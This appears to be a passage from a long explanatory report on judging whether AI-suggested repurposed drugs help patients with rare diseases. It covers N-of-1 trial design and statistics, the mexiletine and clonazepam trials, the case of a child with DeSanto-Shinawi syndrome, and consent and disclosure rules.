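Bayesian statistics does this kind of calculation for the size of the effect. The doctor begins with a prior, a range of effects that seemed plausible before the trial. A sceptical prior might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, meaning that the drug probably does little and could as easily harm as help. The calculation then averages the prior with the trial's result, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. The prior has a weight of 1, and the trial has a weight of 1 / 0.41² ≈ 6, if we treat its standard error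 as known. The new estimate is

(1 × 0 + 6 × −2.0) / 7 ≈ −1.7,

with a 97% chance that the true benefit is at least 1 point.

That 97% is too confident, because four differences give only a rough idea of how much the patient varies. Their standard deviation was 0.82, but the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.5 to 3.0. If the true value were 2, the standard error would be 1.0, the estimate would shrink to −1.0, and the chance of a worthwhile benefit would fall to 50%. A full Bayesian analysis allows for this uncertainty. Without one, the doctor should at least check whether a larger standard deviation would change the decision.

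### Combining trials from several patients

If several patients with the same disease have similar trials, doctors can combine the results. The usual method is a hierarchical model, which estimates the drug's average effect, how much its effect varies between patients, and its effect in each patient, all at the same time. The other patients' results in effect become the prior for the next patient. In the worked example, if similar patients had averaged an improvement of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1, the patient's estimate would be −1.9 instead of −1.7.

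The model gives other patients' results more weight when all the patients respond alike, or when a patient's own results are noisy. It gives them little weight when patients clearly respond differently. Using other patients' results is helpful, but it can mislead if the patients' diseases only appear to be the same. That could easily happen, as shown by the drug for Sanfilippo syndrome that worked on one patient's cells but not on others'.

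The best demonstration comes from mexiletine, an old heart-rhythm drug. Doctors used it off-label for nondystrophic myotonia, a group of rare inherited diseases in which muscles are slow to relax, causing stiffness and pain. Stunnenberg (2019), in *Effect of mexiletine on muscle stiffness in nondystrophic myotonia*, explains that Dutch insurance stopped covering it in 2007 because a review had found no high-quality evidence that it worked, though there was also no evidence that it didn't.

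Stunnenberg's team enrolled 30 adults in double-blind N-of-1 trials. Each patient completed one to four pairs of four-week periods, taking 600 milligrams of mexiletine a day in one period and placebo in the other, with a week's washout between treatments. Patients rated their stiffness daily from 1 to 9, and the team had decided in advance that a reduction of more than 0.75 points would be meaningful. After each pair, the team calculated the probability that the patient was getting a benefit of that size. They ended the patient's trial if the probability was high enough or low enough, and otherwise went on to another pair. Four pairs would have taken about nine months.

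*Effect of Mexiletine on Muscle Stiffness in Patients With Nondystrophic Myotonia* (2018) reports that 24 of the 27 patients who finished had a meaningful benefit. The combined estimate of stiffness was 2.50 on mexiletine and 5.56 on placebo, a difference of 3.06 points (95% credible interval 1.96 to 4.15). Under the model, the probability that the drug had a meaningful effect was essentially 100% for the group as a whole and 93% for the 11 patients with variants in one of the two genes involved.

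The team could also check the method against an earlier conventional crossover trial of the same drug, run by another group. In *Mexiletine for symptoms and signs of myotonia in nondystrophic myotonia* (2012), Statland, Bundy and colleagues found a reduction of 2.69 points (95% confidence interval 2.12 to 3.26). Stunnenberg's team analysed their own data by conventional methods and found a reduction of 3.12 points (2.46 to 3.78). According to Stunnenberg, the new design needed only 11 patients to show what the conventional trial showed with 57.

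This is impressive, but mexiletine was an easy case. Its effect was about four times the smallest meaningful one, and doctors had used it for years and expected it to work. A smaller effect would have needed many more patients or pairs. Blinding may also have failed for many patients, since 70% had stomach or bowel discomfort on mexiletine, compared with 3% on placebo. Statland and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own trial, so the agreement between the two results doesn't rule out a shared bias. Still, expectation alone is unlikely to halve a stiffness score in nearly every patient, and later trials have supported the drug. *Treatment updates in myotonic disorders* describes its benefit as well established.

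When trials are pooled to find out whether a drug works on average, the available time is usually better used to add patients than to add pairs for each patient. Suppose that the drug's true effect varies between patients with a variance of 1, and that the estimate from two pairs in one patient has an error variance of 2. The variance of the estimated average effect across *n* patients is then 3/*n*. Doubling the number of patients halves this, while doubling the number of pairs per patient reduces it only to 2/*n*. Extra pairs are still better for deciding one patient's treatment, so families and researchers may want different trials.

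### Does the method improve care?

N-of-1 trials often change what doctors and patients do. Guyatt's group ran 57 of them over the next few years, and Proto reports that 50 gave a definite answer and 26 doctors changed their treatment recommendations. A commentary from the National Academy of Medicine (2018) cites a study in which 46 of 71 patients with chronic pain changed their medication after such a trial. But a change of treatment isn't necessarily an improvement. To find out whether patients are better off, researchers have to randomise some to an N-of-1 trial and others to ordinary care.

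*Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials* (Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes PREEMPT, the largest such study in chronic pain. The researchers enrolled 215 people in California who had had muscle or joint pain for at least six weeks. Of these, 108 each chose two treatments to compare, and a phone app showed them which to use each day and collected their ratings. The other 107 had their usual care. After six months, pain interfered less with daily life in both groups. The interference score fell by 1.36 points more in the N-of-1 group, on a scale from 41 to 78 (95% confidence interval from 2.91 points better to 0.19 points worse). This difference could easily be due to chance, and even a 2.91-point difference would be small.

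Patients in the N-of-1 group did report more shared decision-making about their medicines, and 88% thought the app could help people like them. Kravitz told Healio (2018) that the main result was "contrary to our expectations".

Some patients may not have acted on what they learned. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* found that preferences changed among 87 people who finished their trials in PREEMPT, but not always in the expected direction. In an older study described by AHRQ, researchers randomly assigned 68 people with chronic lung disease to an N-of-1 trial of theophylline or to ordinary care. Only 7 of the 34 people in the N-of-1 group benefited from the drug, yet 16 of the 34 were taking it a year later, about the same proportion as in the other group. The two groups also had similar symptoms and could walk equally far.

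A study of 51 people with arthritis found no significant difference in pain or function either. Guyatt himself has become sceptical of N-of-1 trials. He told Proto that they should be great in theory, but that patients randomly assigned to them do about as well as those who get usual care.

These results are a good reason not to recommend N-of-1 trials for everyone with back pain, but they are less relevant to an AI suggestion for a rare disease. Patients in PREEMPT were mostly choosing between treatments that already had some evidence behind them, so picking the wrong one didn't matter much. They could also choose treatments such as massage, which can't be blinded. A patient taking an AI suggestion has more to learn, because the drug may well be useless and she might otherwise take it for years. Suppose the drug doesn't help 69 patients, as in the earlier example, but half of them seem to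 improve after starting it. With ordinary follow-up, about 35 would continue taking it, compared with about 4 after a trial with the four-win rule. But no study has tested whether these gains would happen in practice, and they would disappear if patients ignored the results, as many in the theophylline study seem to have done.

### Cost, burden and why the method is rare

Published N-of-1 trials cost more than an ordinary appointment but less than most research. At the University of Washington, Eric Larson's group designed each trial individually and estimated that one took 16.75 hours of staff time. That came to about $500 in 1990, and AHRQ put it at $1,500 to $2,000 in 2013, not counting the drugs. An Australian service spent A$23,280 setting up two standard trials, then about A$600 for each patient. If 200 patients use the trials, the set-up adds about A$116 per patient. If a patient with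 an ultra-rare disease needs her own design, its set-up cost can't be spread across other patients.

The trials may save money if patients stop taking expensive drugs that don't work. In the Australian service, only 17% of patients responded to celecoxib and 24% to gabapentin, but the researchers estimated that over five years the trials would still cost more per patient than ordinary care, by A$1,152 for celecoxib and A$869 for gabapentin. Savings are even less likely for a cheap drug like clonazepam, so a trial would have to be justified by sparing the child side effects.

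Patients also have to put up with months of record-keeping and switching between treatments. One American company tried to make this easier by letting doctors prescribe a trial while it handled the capsules, the website and the analysis. Of 34 patients who enrolled in trials comparing two active drugs, only three completed the full evaluation before the company ran out of money. Patients said they could find out which drug worked by trying each one themselves, and all the drugs had meanwhile become available without a prescription. People with more at stake can be far more persistent. In the mexiletine trials, 27 of 30 patients finished.

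Many doctors don't use the method because they have never heard of it or don't have the time. Some fear that admitting uncertainty so openly will damage their relationship with patients, and one told researchers that it "takes away the doctor's doctoring". It can also be unclear whether a trial needs ethics review, which can delay it. Drug companies have little reason to help, since the trials tend to reveal side effects and patients who don't need the drug.

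As a result, N-of-1 trials have remained rare. Kravitz and Duan cite a search that found 108 published trials or series from 1985 to 2011, whereas PubMed lists nearly 400,000 randomised trials since 2000. Guyatt's service closed when doctors stopped referring patients, and Larson's closed after 34 trials when its funding ended. Selker and colleagues report that most services have depended on research grants and closed when the grants ran out.

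Phones have since made it easier to remind patients and collect their scores, and software can handle the randomisation and much of the analysis. A single doctor will probably still find it hardest to get a matching placebo and find someone who can design the trial. The National Academy of Medicine commentary proposes a shared service with its own pharmacy that would build trials on request. This would suit AI suggestions well, because the capsules, randomisation and statistics are much the same whatever the disease. Larson's group had already shown that one service could handle patients with unrelated problems, spending about two working days on each.

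## What can be concluded when the drug cannot be switched on and off?

Switching a patient repeatedly between a drug and a placebo works only if her disease is fairly stable and the drug's effects wear off. Many patients with untreatable diseases don't meet these conditions.

Some patients get worse too fast for doctors to compare periods on and off a drug. A child who loses abilities every month starts each period from a lower point than the last. Some treatments also have lasting effects. A cancer that a drug has put into remission can't be used to test the drug again a month later, and skills gained during treatment, such as walking, last after it ends.

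Stopping can also be dangerous. People who suddenly stop clonazepam after taking it regularly can have seizures, and the risk may be higher in Jorie Kraus's syndrome. *Complementary vertebrate Wac models exhibit phenotypes relevant to DeSanto-Shinawi Syndrome* (Lee, Stafford and colleagues, 2025) reports seizures in about 40% of patients. The study also tested mice with only one working copy of the Wac gene. A low dose of a drug that blocks GABA, the calming brain chemical whose effect clonazepam strengthens, often caused seizures in these mice but rarely in normal ones.

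When a drug cannot be switched on and off, doctors have to use weaker methods, which replace the repeated placebo periods with some other estimate of what would have happened without the drug.

### One switch on a random date

The patient can start on placebo and switch once to the drug, on a date that a pharmacist picks at random and keeps secret. She never has to stop the drug during the trial, and the design still works if the drug's effect is permanent.

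Suppose there are ten possible dates, a week apart. After the trial, the doctor calculates how much the patient's average score improved from before the real date to after it, then does the same for the other nine dates. If the drug did nothing, the real date had a 1 in 10 chance of showing the largest improvement. With *k* possible dates, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/*k*, however well the drug works, so reaching 0.05 requires at least 20 dates.

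Steady development won't produce a false positive. If a child's score rises by 0.1 points every week for 30 weeks, the average after any date is 1.5 points higher than the average before it, so no date stands out. A spurt near the real date could still mislead the doctor.

Combining patients makes the evidence much stronger. If three children each have ten possible start dates, and each improves most at her actual start date, the p-value is 1/1,000. Because the children start at different times, a shared event such as a school holiday can't easily explain all three results.

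The method suits drugs that act quickly. If a benefit builds up over months, the real date will look much like the dates around it. The patient also has to spend some time on placebo, and a dying patient may not have enough time left for that.

### Comparison with untreated patients

If nobody can take a placebo, doctors can compare the treated patient with records of how the disease progresses without treatment. This works well when nearly all untreated patients do badly. In 2017 researchers reported on 15 infants who had received a gene therapy for the severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. All 15 were alive at 20 months without permanent breathing support, compared with 8% of an earlier group of untreated infants. No plausible difference between the two groups could explain so large a gap.

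Children with Jorie's syndrome vary much more. *Report of DeSanto-Shinawi Syndrome in Three Boys With Two Novel Variants* (Rahbeeni, Alwadani and colleagues, 2024) describes three boys who were all late to move and talk. Two had low muscle tone, one had epilepsy, and one had a heart defect. Researchers are still collecting the records that a good comparison would need. University Hospital, Clermont-Ferrand's *Further Delineation of the De Santo Shinawi Syndrome Phenotype* describes a study that began in November 2024 and aims to include 50 patients, partly to learn how the syndrome changes over time. It uses past records, which may not give the exact age when a child first stood or spoke. Even excellent records of children who lack only WAC might not be a good comparison for Jorie, who is missing 26 other genes.

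Treated patients also differ from untreated ones in ways that have nothing to do with the drug. A family that finds an experimental treatment may live near a better hospital or have more time for therapy. In a fatal disease, survival can distort the comparison. A child who starts a drug at age three has already lived to three, so comparing her survival with that of everyone diagnosed at birth would make even a useless drug look good.

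### Comparison with the previous cancer treatment

Cancer doctors often compare a new drug with the patient's own previous treatment. They divide the time the cancer took to progress on the new drug by the time it took on the old one, and commonly count a ratio of at least 1.3 as a success. Cancers usually become resistant sooner with each treatment, so if a cancer takes longer to progress on a later drug, that suggests the drug is working. By this standard, the cell-testing study that Premaratne and Ameratunga cite had a success rate of 54%.

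Luck can easily produce a ratio of 1.3, though. Suppose that the two treatments are equally good, that the cancer is equally likely to progress in any month, and that the two times are independent. The chance that the second time is at least *r* times the first is then

1 / (1 + *r*),

which is 43% for a ratio of 1.3. A success rate of 54% in 56 patients isn't clearly better than that. If the cancer would normally progress twice as fast on the later treatment, the chance falls to 1 / (1 + 2 × 1.3) ≈ 28%, and 54% looks much more impressive. Without a control group, it is hard to know which figure is closer to the truth.

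For one patient, a ratio just above 1.3 means very little. If the old drug failed after eight weeks, the new one needs to last only about two and a half weeks longer to reach that ratio, and doctors may not scan the patient often enough to measure such a small difference.

A long record of earlier treatments is much more informative. If the earlier remissions of the surgeon with Castleman disease had lasted four months on average, with the same chance of relapse each month, the chance of a remission lasting at least 22 months, as his did on adalimumab, would have been about 0.4%.

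### Effects too large to need a trial

Doctors could see that insulin worked without a randomised trial. In the early 1920s, children with type 1 diabetes were dying within months or a few years of diagnosis, but children close to death recovered within days of their first injections.

In 2007, the researchers Paul Glasziou, Iain Chalmers and their colleagues suggested that bias alone is unlikely to explain an outcome that happens ten times as often with a treatment as without it. A fast effect is also more convincing, because it leaves less time for anything else to cause the change. But doctors need to know how the patient would have done without the treatment, and the outcome should be hard to misjudge, which makes survival a better outcome to use than a parent's impression of a child's speech.

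Doctors also have to count the patients who took the drug and died. About 5% of people with *Balamuthia* brain infections used to survive, so the chance that the first two patients on nitroxoline would both survive by luck was 0.05², or 1 in 400. But if 20 patients had taken the drug and doctors had reported only the survivors, the chance of at least two surviving by luck would have been about 26%.

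### Did clonazepam help Jorie?

The best evidence is the timing. Suppose Jorie was going to start walking behind a walker anyway at some point in a particular six-month period, with every week equally likely. The chance of her starting in the week after her first dose was then 1 in 26, or about 4%. The date of that dose seems to have depended on laboratory work and on ethical and legal review, not on how she was developing.

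She also began climbing stairs and saying words that week, which makes a coincidence less likely. But multiplying the probability of a coincidence by another 1/26 for each skill would be wrong, because a child who becomes steady enough to use a walker may soon manage stairs too.

Two other facts suggest a real effect. Clonazepam relaxes muscles, so unless it was also helping Jorie in some way, it would more likely have made her less steady. Her progress has also continued, and Polikoff reports that she is still narrowing the gap with other children her age. A week of parental excitement probably wouldn't explain that, although she would have kept developing without the drug too.

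The 4% figure is too low, however, since people heard about Jorie only because she improved so quickly. If 20 children started useless drugs, the chance that at least one would improve similarly by chance in the first week would be 54%. Jorie was one of BabyFORce's first patients, so the programme had few earlier failures to leave out, but many other doctors and families also try repurposed drugs.

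It would also help to know what Jorie could do before the first dose. Her mother told Delayed Gratification that she had been "like the Leaning Tower of Pisa", tilting and falling forward, and then suddenly walked. The home video that impressed Rob Galloway shows her tottering behind a walker, but it doesn't show whether she could have done so a week earlier. Her doctors had assessed five areas of her development at age one. Repeating those assessments just before the first dose and a few weeks afterwards would have given a far better comparison, but the public accounts include no such scores.

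Practice may explain part of the change. *Chromosome 10 deletion treated with an antiseizure medication* reports that Jorie needed physical and speech therapy from early on, and some of that therapy may have been about to produce results. Once she had taken a few steps, her parents may also have encouraged her to try many more.

On balance, clonazepam probably did help Jorie. It is much less certain that it helped by raising WAC.

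### Could extra WAC work within a day?

Jorie began stepping sideways the day after her first dose. Clonazepam's direct effect on the brain is easily fast enough to explain this. According to van der Sluijs and colleagues, the drug peaks in the blood one to four hours after a dose and has a half-life of 20 to 40 hours. If Jorie's dose stayed the same, she would have reached between a third and just over half of her eventual drug level after one day.

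An effect through WAC needs more steps. Her cells would first have to make more of the protein. The extra protein would then have to change the activity of the genes WAC helps control, and those changes would have to alter how her nerve cells work. Cells can raise their production of a protein within hours, so a small early effect is possible. But if too little WAC had disrupted her brain's development, one night was very little time to repair it.

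The blood tests don't settle the question, because Mayo Clinic reports only that gene expression was normal "within one month", and Jorie was already using the walker after three days.

Jorie's mother's description fits a direct effect on the brain rather well. She told KARE 11 that Jorie had seemed to take information in but "couldn't figure out what to do with it". If Jorie already had some of these abilities but something was stopping her from using them, a drug that changes how nerve cells signal might soon let her use them.

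There is some evidence that GABA signalling is faulty in this syndrome. The mice that Lee and colleagues bred had 64% less WAC protein in their brains than normal. They also seemed to have about 18% fewer of one type of GABA-producing cell, although further tests suggested that the cells were still there but made less of the protein used to count them. Zebrafish without one of their versions of the gene also had signs of a GABA problem. Clonazepam might therefore help by strengthening GABA signalling, whether or not it raises WAC. But this evidence is thin. The cell counts came from three mice in each group, and the mice moved normally, so they are of little use for explaining why a child would start to walk.

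Clonazepam might also have suppressed epileptic activity that nobody had noticed. *Self-limited focal epilepsy and childhood apraxia of speech with WAC pathogenic variants* (Alawadhi, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) reports on four patients, two of whom had abnormal bursts of electrical activity in the brain during sleep. The paper suggests that epilepsy in this syndrome may belong to a group of epilepsies that affect language. The DESSH Foundation's *DESSH Publications* (2026), a list of research on the syndrome, includes two papers about patients with nearly continuous epileptic activity during sleep. The reports about Jorie don't mention seizures, but such activity can occur without obvious ones. Doctors could have checked for it by recording her brain activity during sleep before the first dose.

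If the drug works, Jorie's family may not care why, but the reason matters more for other children. If the benefit comes from GABA, it might fade as the body gets used to the drug, as often happens with clonazepam and related medicines. Doctors would also learn little from measuring WAC in the blood, and might do better with a different drug that acts on GABA. The AI search would then have found a useful drug partly by luck, since Lambert and Thompson had asked it for drugs that raise WAC.

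Researchers could test this in the mice by comparing clonazepam with a related drug that doesn't raise WAC. If both drugs helped equally, the extra WAC would not be necessary for the benefit.

Other doctors also need more detail about Jorie's treatment. KARE 11 reported in July 2025 that Thompson and Lambert would publish their findings at the end of that month, but the DESSH Foundation's list of papers, which runs to April 2026, includes none on clonazepam.

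### Clonazepam for ARID1B

A Dutch team had already tested clonazepam in another genetic form of intellectual disability, in which people have only one working copy of the gene ARID1B. The case for trying it there looked at least as good as it did for Jorie. Mice with the same fault have fewer of the nerve cells that release GABA. Within 30 to 60 minutes of a single dose of clonazepam, the mice were better at recognising objects, showed more interest in unfamiliar mice and seemed less anxious.

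Van der Sluijs and colleagues began with a blinded crossover trial. They approached 47 families, and 16 patients aged 6 to 33 took part. The two treatment periods lasted 22 days each, separated by a three-week washout. Parents then said whether the patient had changed.

| Parents' report | Clonazepam | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 7 | 2 |
| No change | 2 | 13 |
| Worse | 6 | 0 |
| Stopped early because of a reaction to the drug | 1 | 0 |

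Four of the seven patients who improved on clonazepam were said to speak more, a change Jorie's parents also noticed. But nearly half of all patients got worse or had to stop taking it, mostly because of side effects, and eight of the 16 reported fatigue. Teachers and carers saw no overall benefit, rating four patients as better, five as worse and two as unchanged. Scores on tests of attention, balance, finger tapping and word-finding did not differ between clonazepam and placebo.

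Sleep was the exception. Patients wore a watch that recorded an average of 4.8 hours of deep sleep a night on clonazepam and 3.4 hours on placebo. They also woke about twice a night instead of four times. (Better sleep might have helped Jorie during the day too.)

Parents may have been able to tell which treatment was which. They reported no change in 13 of 15 patients on placebo, but in only two of 15 on clonazepam. Van der Sluijs and colleagues interpret the low number of improvements on placebo as a sign that expectation had little influence, but the same pattern would appear if tiredness had revealed to parents when the patient was taking clonazepam.

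Before the crossover trial was unblinded, the team offered single-patient trials to the three families who asked to continue. Doctors first found the lowest dose that seemed to work for each patient and agreed on personal goals with the parents. The patients then took placebo openly for four weeks, entered a six-week blinded period, and took clonazepam openly for the last four weeks. A pharmacist randomly chose when to switch from placebo to clonazepam during the blinded period.

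All three patients moved closer to their goals over the 14 weeks, but only one clearly improved at the hidden switch. Another patient's scores rose in the final weeks, when her parents knew she was taking clonazepam. Van der Sluijs and colleagues call this a clear case of expectation bias. They considered the goals and the parents' comments together and found an effect on sleep in two patients and a possible small effect on behaviour in one. The families of those two patients stopped the drug, and the third family took time to think about the results. The team concluded that clonazepam "has no additional therapeutic value in *ARID1B* patients".

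That conclusion is a little too strong. With 15 patients completing the crossover trial, the team had a 67% chance of detecting the one-point improvement they were looking for, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Three weeks is also a short time to improve learning or speech. Half of the patients were 17 or older, so a drug that works only in early childhood would probably have failed this trial.

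The single-switch trials were even less able to detect a benefit. Patients got new medication every two weeks during the six-week blinded period, which allowed only three or four possible dates for the switch. Even with four dates, no single patient's result could have a p-value below 0.25. Finding the right dose first was sensible, but it also taught parents what the drug's effects looked like. But the three families had asked to continue, presumably because they thought the drug was helping, so if clonazepam had large benefits, these patients were the most likely to show them.

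The Dutch trial doesn't refute Jorie's result, because it concerned a different gene, ARID1B. Its relevance to her depends on how clonazepam helped her. If the drug worked by raising WAC, we can learn almost nothing about her from the trial, since nobody gave those patients the drug for that purpose. If it worked by strengthening GABA, the trial is more worrying, because the Dutch team hoped that same effect would help their patients. Either way, the trial is a good reason not to treat parents' reports of better speech as proof.

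### The follow-up study

Mayo has planned a study of clonazepam in more children with Jorie's syndrome. Piccirillo reports that it will enrol patients under 18, including some outside the United States, and give them all the drug. Researchers will measure WAC in the blood, and patients will have behavioural tests at the start, six months and 12 months. Enrolment will run for about two years. Patients who already take clonazepam can't join, which makes sense because researchers couldn't measure their condition before treatment.

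In March 2026 the study still needed an ethics committee's approval, which Mayo expected within 30 to 90 days. By late May, Cures Within Reach, one of its funders, listed it as current research. The listing doesn't include results or indicate whether any child had started treatment.

A parallel study is planned at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London. Galloway's charity, Rare People, has raised £100,000 for the first phase, enough to cover a limited number of children for one year. The study will follow Mayo's protocol, except that the hospital will do all the treatment and testing itself. It may also accept adults, as well as patients from other countries whose own doctors won't prescribe the drug.

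These studies should show whether clonazepam raises WAC in the blood of other patients, how often it causes side effects, and whether families want to continue it for a year. If WAC doesn't rise in most of the children, the original theory will be in doubt. The studies could also find a very large effect, for example if children who had made almost no progress for years all began to talk.

They are poorly suited to detecting a smaller benefit, because all the children will be six months older at the second test and everyone will know they are taking the drug. The schedule could also miss the most striking part of Jorie's response, its speed, because a child who learns to walk in the first week may look the same at six months as one who learns in the fifth month. Weekly home videos, starting a month or two before the first dose and scored blind, would fix this cheaply.

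A delayed start would help even more. Researchers could randomly assign half the children to start clonazepam at once and the other half after six months. The tests already planned at zero, six and 12 months would fit this design. At six months, researchers could compare treated children with untreated ones of similar age. By 12 months, all the children would be taking the drug. If those who started first were still ahead, that would support Thompson's view that early treatment matters, although the others might still be catching up.

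This design has drawbacks. If early treatment matters, six months without the drug could harm a toddler. Some parents would refuse to wait, since any willing doctor can prescribe clonazepam. The study would also be small. With ten children in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit was about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large. Without a placebo during the wait, parents' hopes could also affect the results.

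For a response as fast as Jorie's, a blinded start on a random date would be a better test. Each child might have ten possible starting dates, a week apart, and take an identical-looking placebo until the drug began. No child would wait more than about ten weeks, and none would have to stop the drug to complete the test. If only two children took part, and both improved most at their actual starting dates, the p-value would be 1/100. The London team may find this easier to arrange than Mayo, because one hospital pharmacy could prepare all the bottles.

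## What should the patient or family be told and agree to?

In ordinary care, a doctor explains a treatment and the patient agrees, often without signing anything. In research, an ethics committee normally approves a written consent form before the patient signs it. A child who is the first to take a drug for her disease doesn't fit neatly into either category, because her doctors want both to help her and to learn whether the drug works.

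### Care or research?

American hospitals use definitions of care and research that go back to the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics. Samuel and Wootton (2022) explain in *Personalized Trial Ethics and Institutional Review Board Submissions* that care aims solely at one patient's well-being and has "a reasonable expectation of success". Research is a systematic investigation that aims to produce generalisable knowledge, which applies to other patients. A drug with a 10% chance of working may not offer a reasonable expectation of success, but that alone doesn't turn its use into research. Under the Belmont Report, a procedure isn't research merely because it is new or untested.

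These definitions depend on the doctor's intent, which is hard for others to judge, so hospitals and journals look for signs such as randomisation and a plan to publish. Samuel and Wootton imagine a doctor who wants to know whether an antidepressant relieves a patient's irritable bowel syndrome. If she simply prescribes it and asks how he feels, she needs nobody's permission. If she compares it with a placebo in random order, does the same for several patients and plans a paper, many hospitals would call this research, even though she is checking more carefully for side effects.

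Neither publication nor randomisation is a reliable sign of research. Doctors publish case reports about ordinary care, and a doctor may randomise the order of one patient's treatments only to find out which suits that patient. At Samuel and Wootton's university, doctors gave adolescents with high blood pressure three common drugs in random order, for two weeks each. The ethics committee classed this as quality improvement, and families gave verbal consent. When the team later randomly assigned children to either this kind of trial or ordinary care, it submitted the study as research.

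Ethics committees also disagree with one another about whether N-of-1 trials are research. In a US survey, 43% of respondents considered them research, and another 32% were unsure or decided case by case. But all 12 respondents whose committees had a policy on such trials said it did not count them as research.

In *Toward responsible clinical n-of-1 strategies for rare diseases*, Defelippe, van Thiel and colleagues (2023) argue that some N-of-1 trials are "optimized clinical care" and should follow the rules for care. To qualify under the later blueprint for epilepsy by Defelippe and colleagues, a trial must aim to improve one patient's treatment, use only the kinds of measurements that ordinary care involves, and test a licensed drug whose likely benefits outweigh its risks. An expert panel reviews the drug, the hospital approves the general approach, and the patient or a representative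 gives written consent.

Stunnenberg, Deinum and colleagues (2020), in *N-of-1 Trials*, set similar conditions, which their Dutch hospital adopted in 2017. The drug's side effects must be mild, or the disease serious enough to justify them. Doctors may not add invasive or burdensome tests, and they must analyse each patient's results separately. Stunnenberg and colleagues point out that ordinary trial-and-error prescribing is so open to bias that one could call it the less ethical choice.

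Under these conditions, a blinded trial of clonazepam in one child with Jorie Kraus's syndrome could count as care. If doctors drew extra blood just to measure WAC, or pooled the results of several children, the trial would become research.

*A conceptual model and practical guidance for the development, administration, and evaluation* (Perillat, McFadyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposing view. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argues that only the benefits to society can justify the risks of a first trial of a gene therapy in people, so nobody should call it treatment. Others point out that N-of-1 trials often produce generalisable knowledge, since 60% of published ones belong to a series of patients with the same condition. Kimmelman's argument is much weaker for an old drug with familiar side effects. But treating the first patient often teaches doctors something about treating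 the next, and an ethics committee can protect a patient whose doctors are eager to learn.

Perillat and colleagues suggest judging each part of a treatment separately instead of giving the whole treatment one label. This seems the most practical approach to AI suggestions. Polikoff describes BabyFORce, the Mayo programme that treated Jorie, as both research and treatment. Families in such a programme should be told which parts are meant to help their child and which are meant to help other people.

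Doctors still have to follow local law. In the United Kingdom, a plan that allocates treatments in advance needs approval as research. In the United States, a placebo comparison counts as a clinical investigation under the FDA's rules even if the doctor regards it as care, so the doctor should consult the ethics committee.

### What the Declaration of Helsinki says

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki is the best-known international statement of research ethics. It isn't law, but many ethics committees and journals follow it. The 2013 version said that a doctor "may use" an unproven treatment when proven ones did not exist or had failed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people cited that phrase to justify using drugs that had already proved ineffective, and the 2024 revision removed the phrase.

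The new paragraph covers patients whose approved options are inadequate or ineffective and who can't join a trial. Before treating them, the doctor must seek expert advice, weigh the risks, burdens and benefits, and obtain informed consent. The doctor must also record the results, share them when appropriate, avoid compromising trials, and never use such treatment to get around the protections for research participants. Researchers should then study whether the treatment is safe and effective.

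Mayo's planned study of clonazepam in more children is the kind of follow-up the Declaration asks for, and a doctor should tell the next family about it before prescribing the drug. Cures Within Reach describes the study as decentralised, so some children may be able to take part without living near Mayo. A child who can join it no longer meets the Declaration's condition that a trial be impossible. The study also excludes patients who already take clonazepam, so prescribing the drug first may make the child ineligible.

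### What consent should cover

Before the first dose, the family should hear about:

- the evidence, including the fact that nobody has run a trial of this drug in this disease, and how many patients are known to have tried it
- the likely chance of benefit, as a range, and why the true figure could be lower
- the known harms, which of them this disease could make worse, and the possibility of harms nobody has seen yet
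- the alternatives, including open trials, waiting for more evidence and taking no drug
- the cost, and who will pay if the drug works and the patient needs it for years
- what improvement the doctor expects, by when, and who will judge it
- when the doctor will stop the drug, and how
- who will see the patient's data, and whether the doctor hopes to publish

Many doctors would rather say "we don't know" than estimate the chance that a treatment will help. This is honest, but hopeful parents may hear it as "it will probably work". Parents learn more from a range and the reasons for it, and the range is easier to understand as a number of children out of ten.

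Defelippe and colleagues suggest agreeing on stopping rules for four situations: the drug doesn't help, the side effects are intolerable, the patient gets worse by more than the disease's normal fluctuations, or the benefit is so clear that further comparison with placebo is pointless. For a child with seizures, one rule might be to stop if the seizures become 50% more frequent.

In Europe, Defelippe and colleagues ask patients separately whether doctors may use their de-identified data to improve estimates for later patients or to persuade insurers to pay. But removing a child's name does little to hide her identity if only about a hundred people are known to have her syndrome. A case report that gives her age, hospital and exact deletion could easily identify her. The family should know this before they decide whether to share her data, and refusing shouldn't affect her treatment.

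### Must the doctor say that the use is off-label?

US federal law generally doesn't require informed consent for an ordinary prescription. Consent is mostly governed by state law. About half the states follow *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 case, and require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Most of the others require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would. Courts have often decided that doctors don't have to mention a product's regulatory status. In 2001, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that surgeons did not have to tell a patient how the FDA classified the screws they put in the patient's spine.

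This makes some sense, since a parent who hears only that methotrexate is off-label for juvenile dermatomyositis might worry for no good reason. But a court could still decide that a patient needed to know how little evidence there was, even if it didn't think the off-label status mattered.

Doctors elsewhere often have to tell patients more. The UK's General Medical Council lets doctors explain off-label use in general terms when authoritative guidance supports it, but expects a fuller explanation when the use isn't routine. Chinese law requires consent, but in one survey that Liang and Cai reviewed, a quarter of the larger hospitals did not ask for it.

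When an AI suggests a treatment, the doctor should always mention that the use is off-label and explain what this means in practice, because "The FDA hasn't approved it for this" could describe either methotrexate or a drug that no child with the disease has ever taken.

### Must the doctor mention the AI?

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a student article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that patients have a right to know when AI plays a meaningful part in a medical judgement. Courts already treat a change of surgeon or a trainee's involvement as important to patients, and the article applies the same reasoning to AI. The doctor would have to acknowledge the AI's role but not explain how the software works. The article's main example is radiology, but the argument applies at least as well to a drug that nobody would have considered without an AI search.

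The law is changing quickly and unevenly. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the US has no comprehensive federal framework and that 22 states enacted 33 laws on AI in health care in the first seven months of 2026. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) includes rules on patient consent in California and Rhode Island. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, California enacted more than 20 further AI laws in the autumn, three of which will significantly affect health care.

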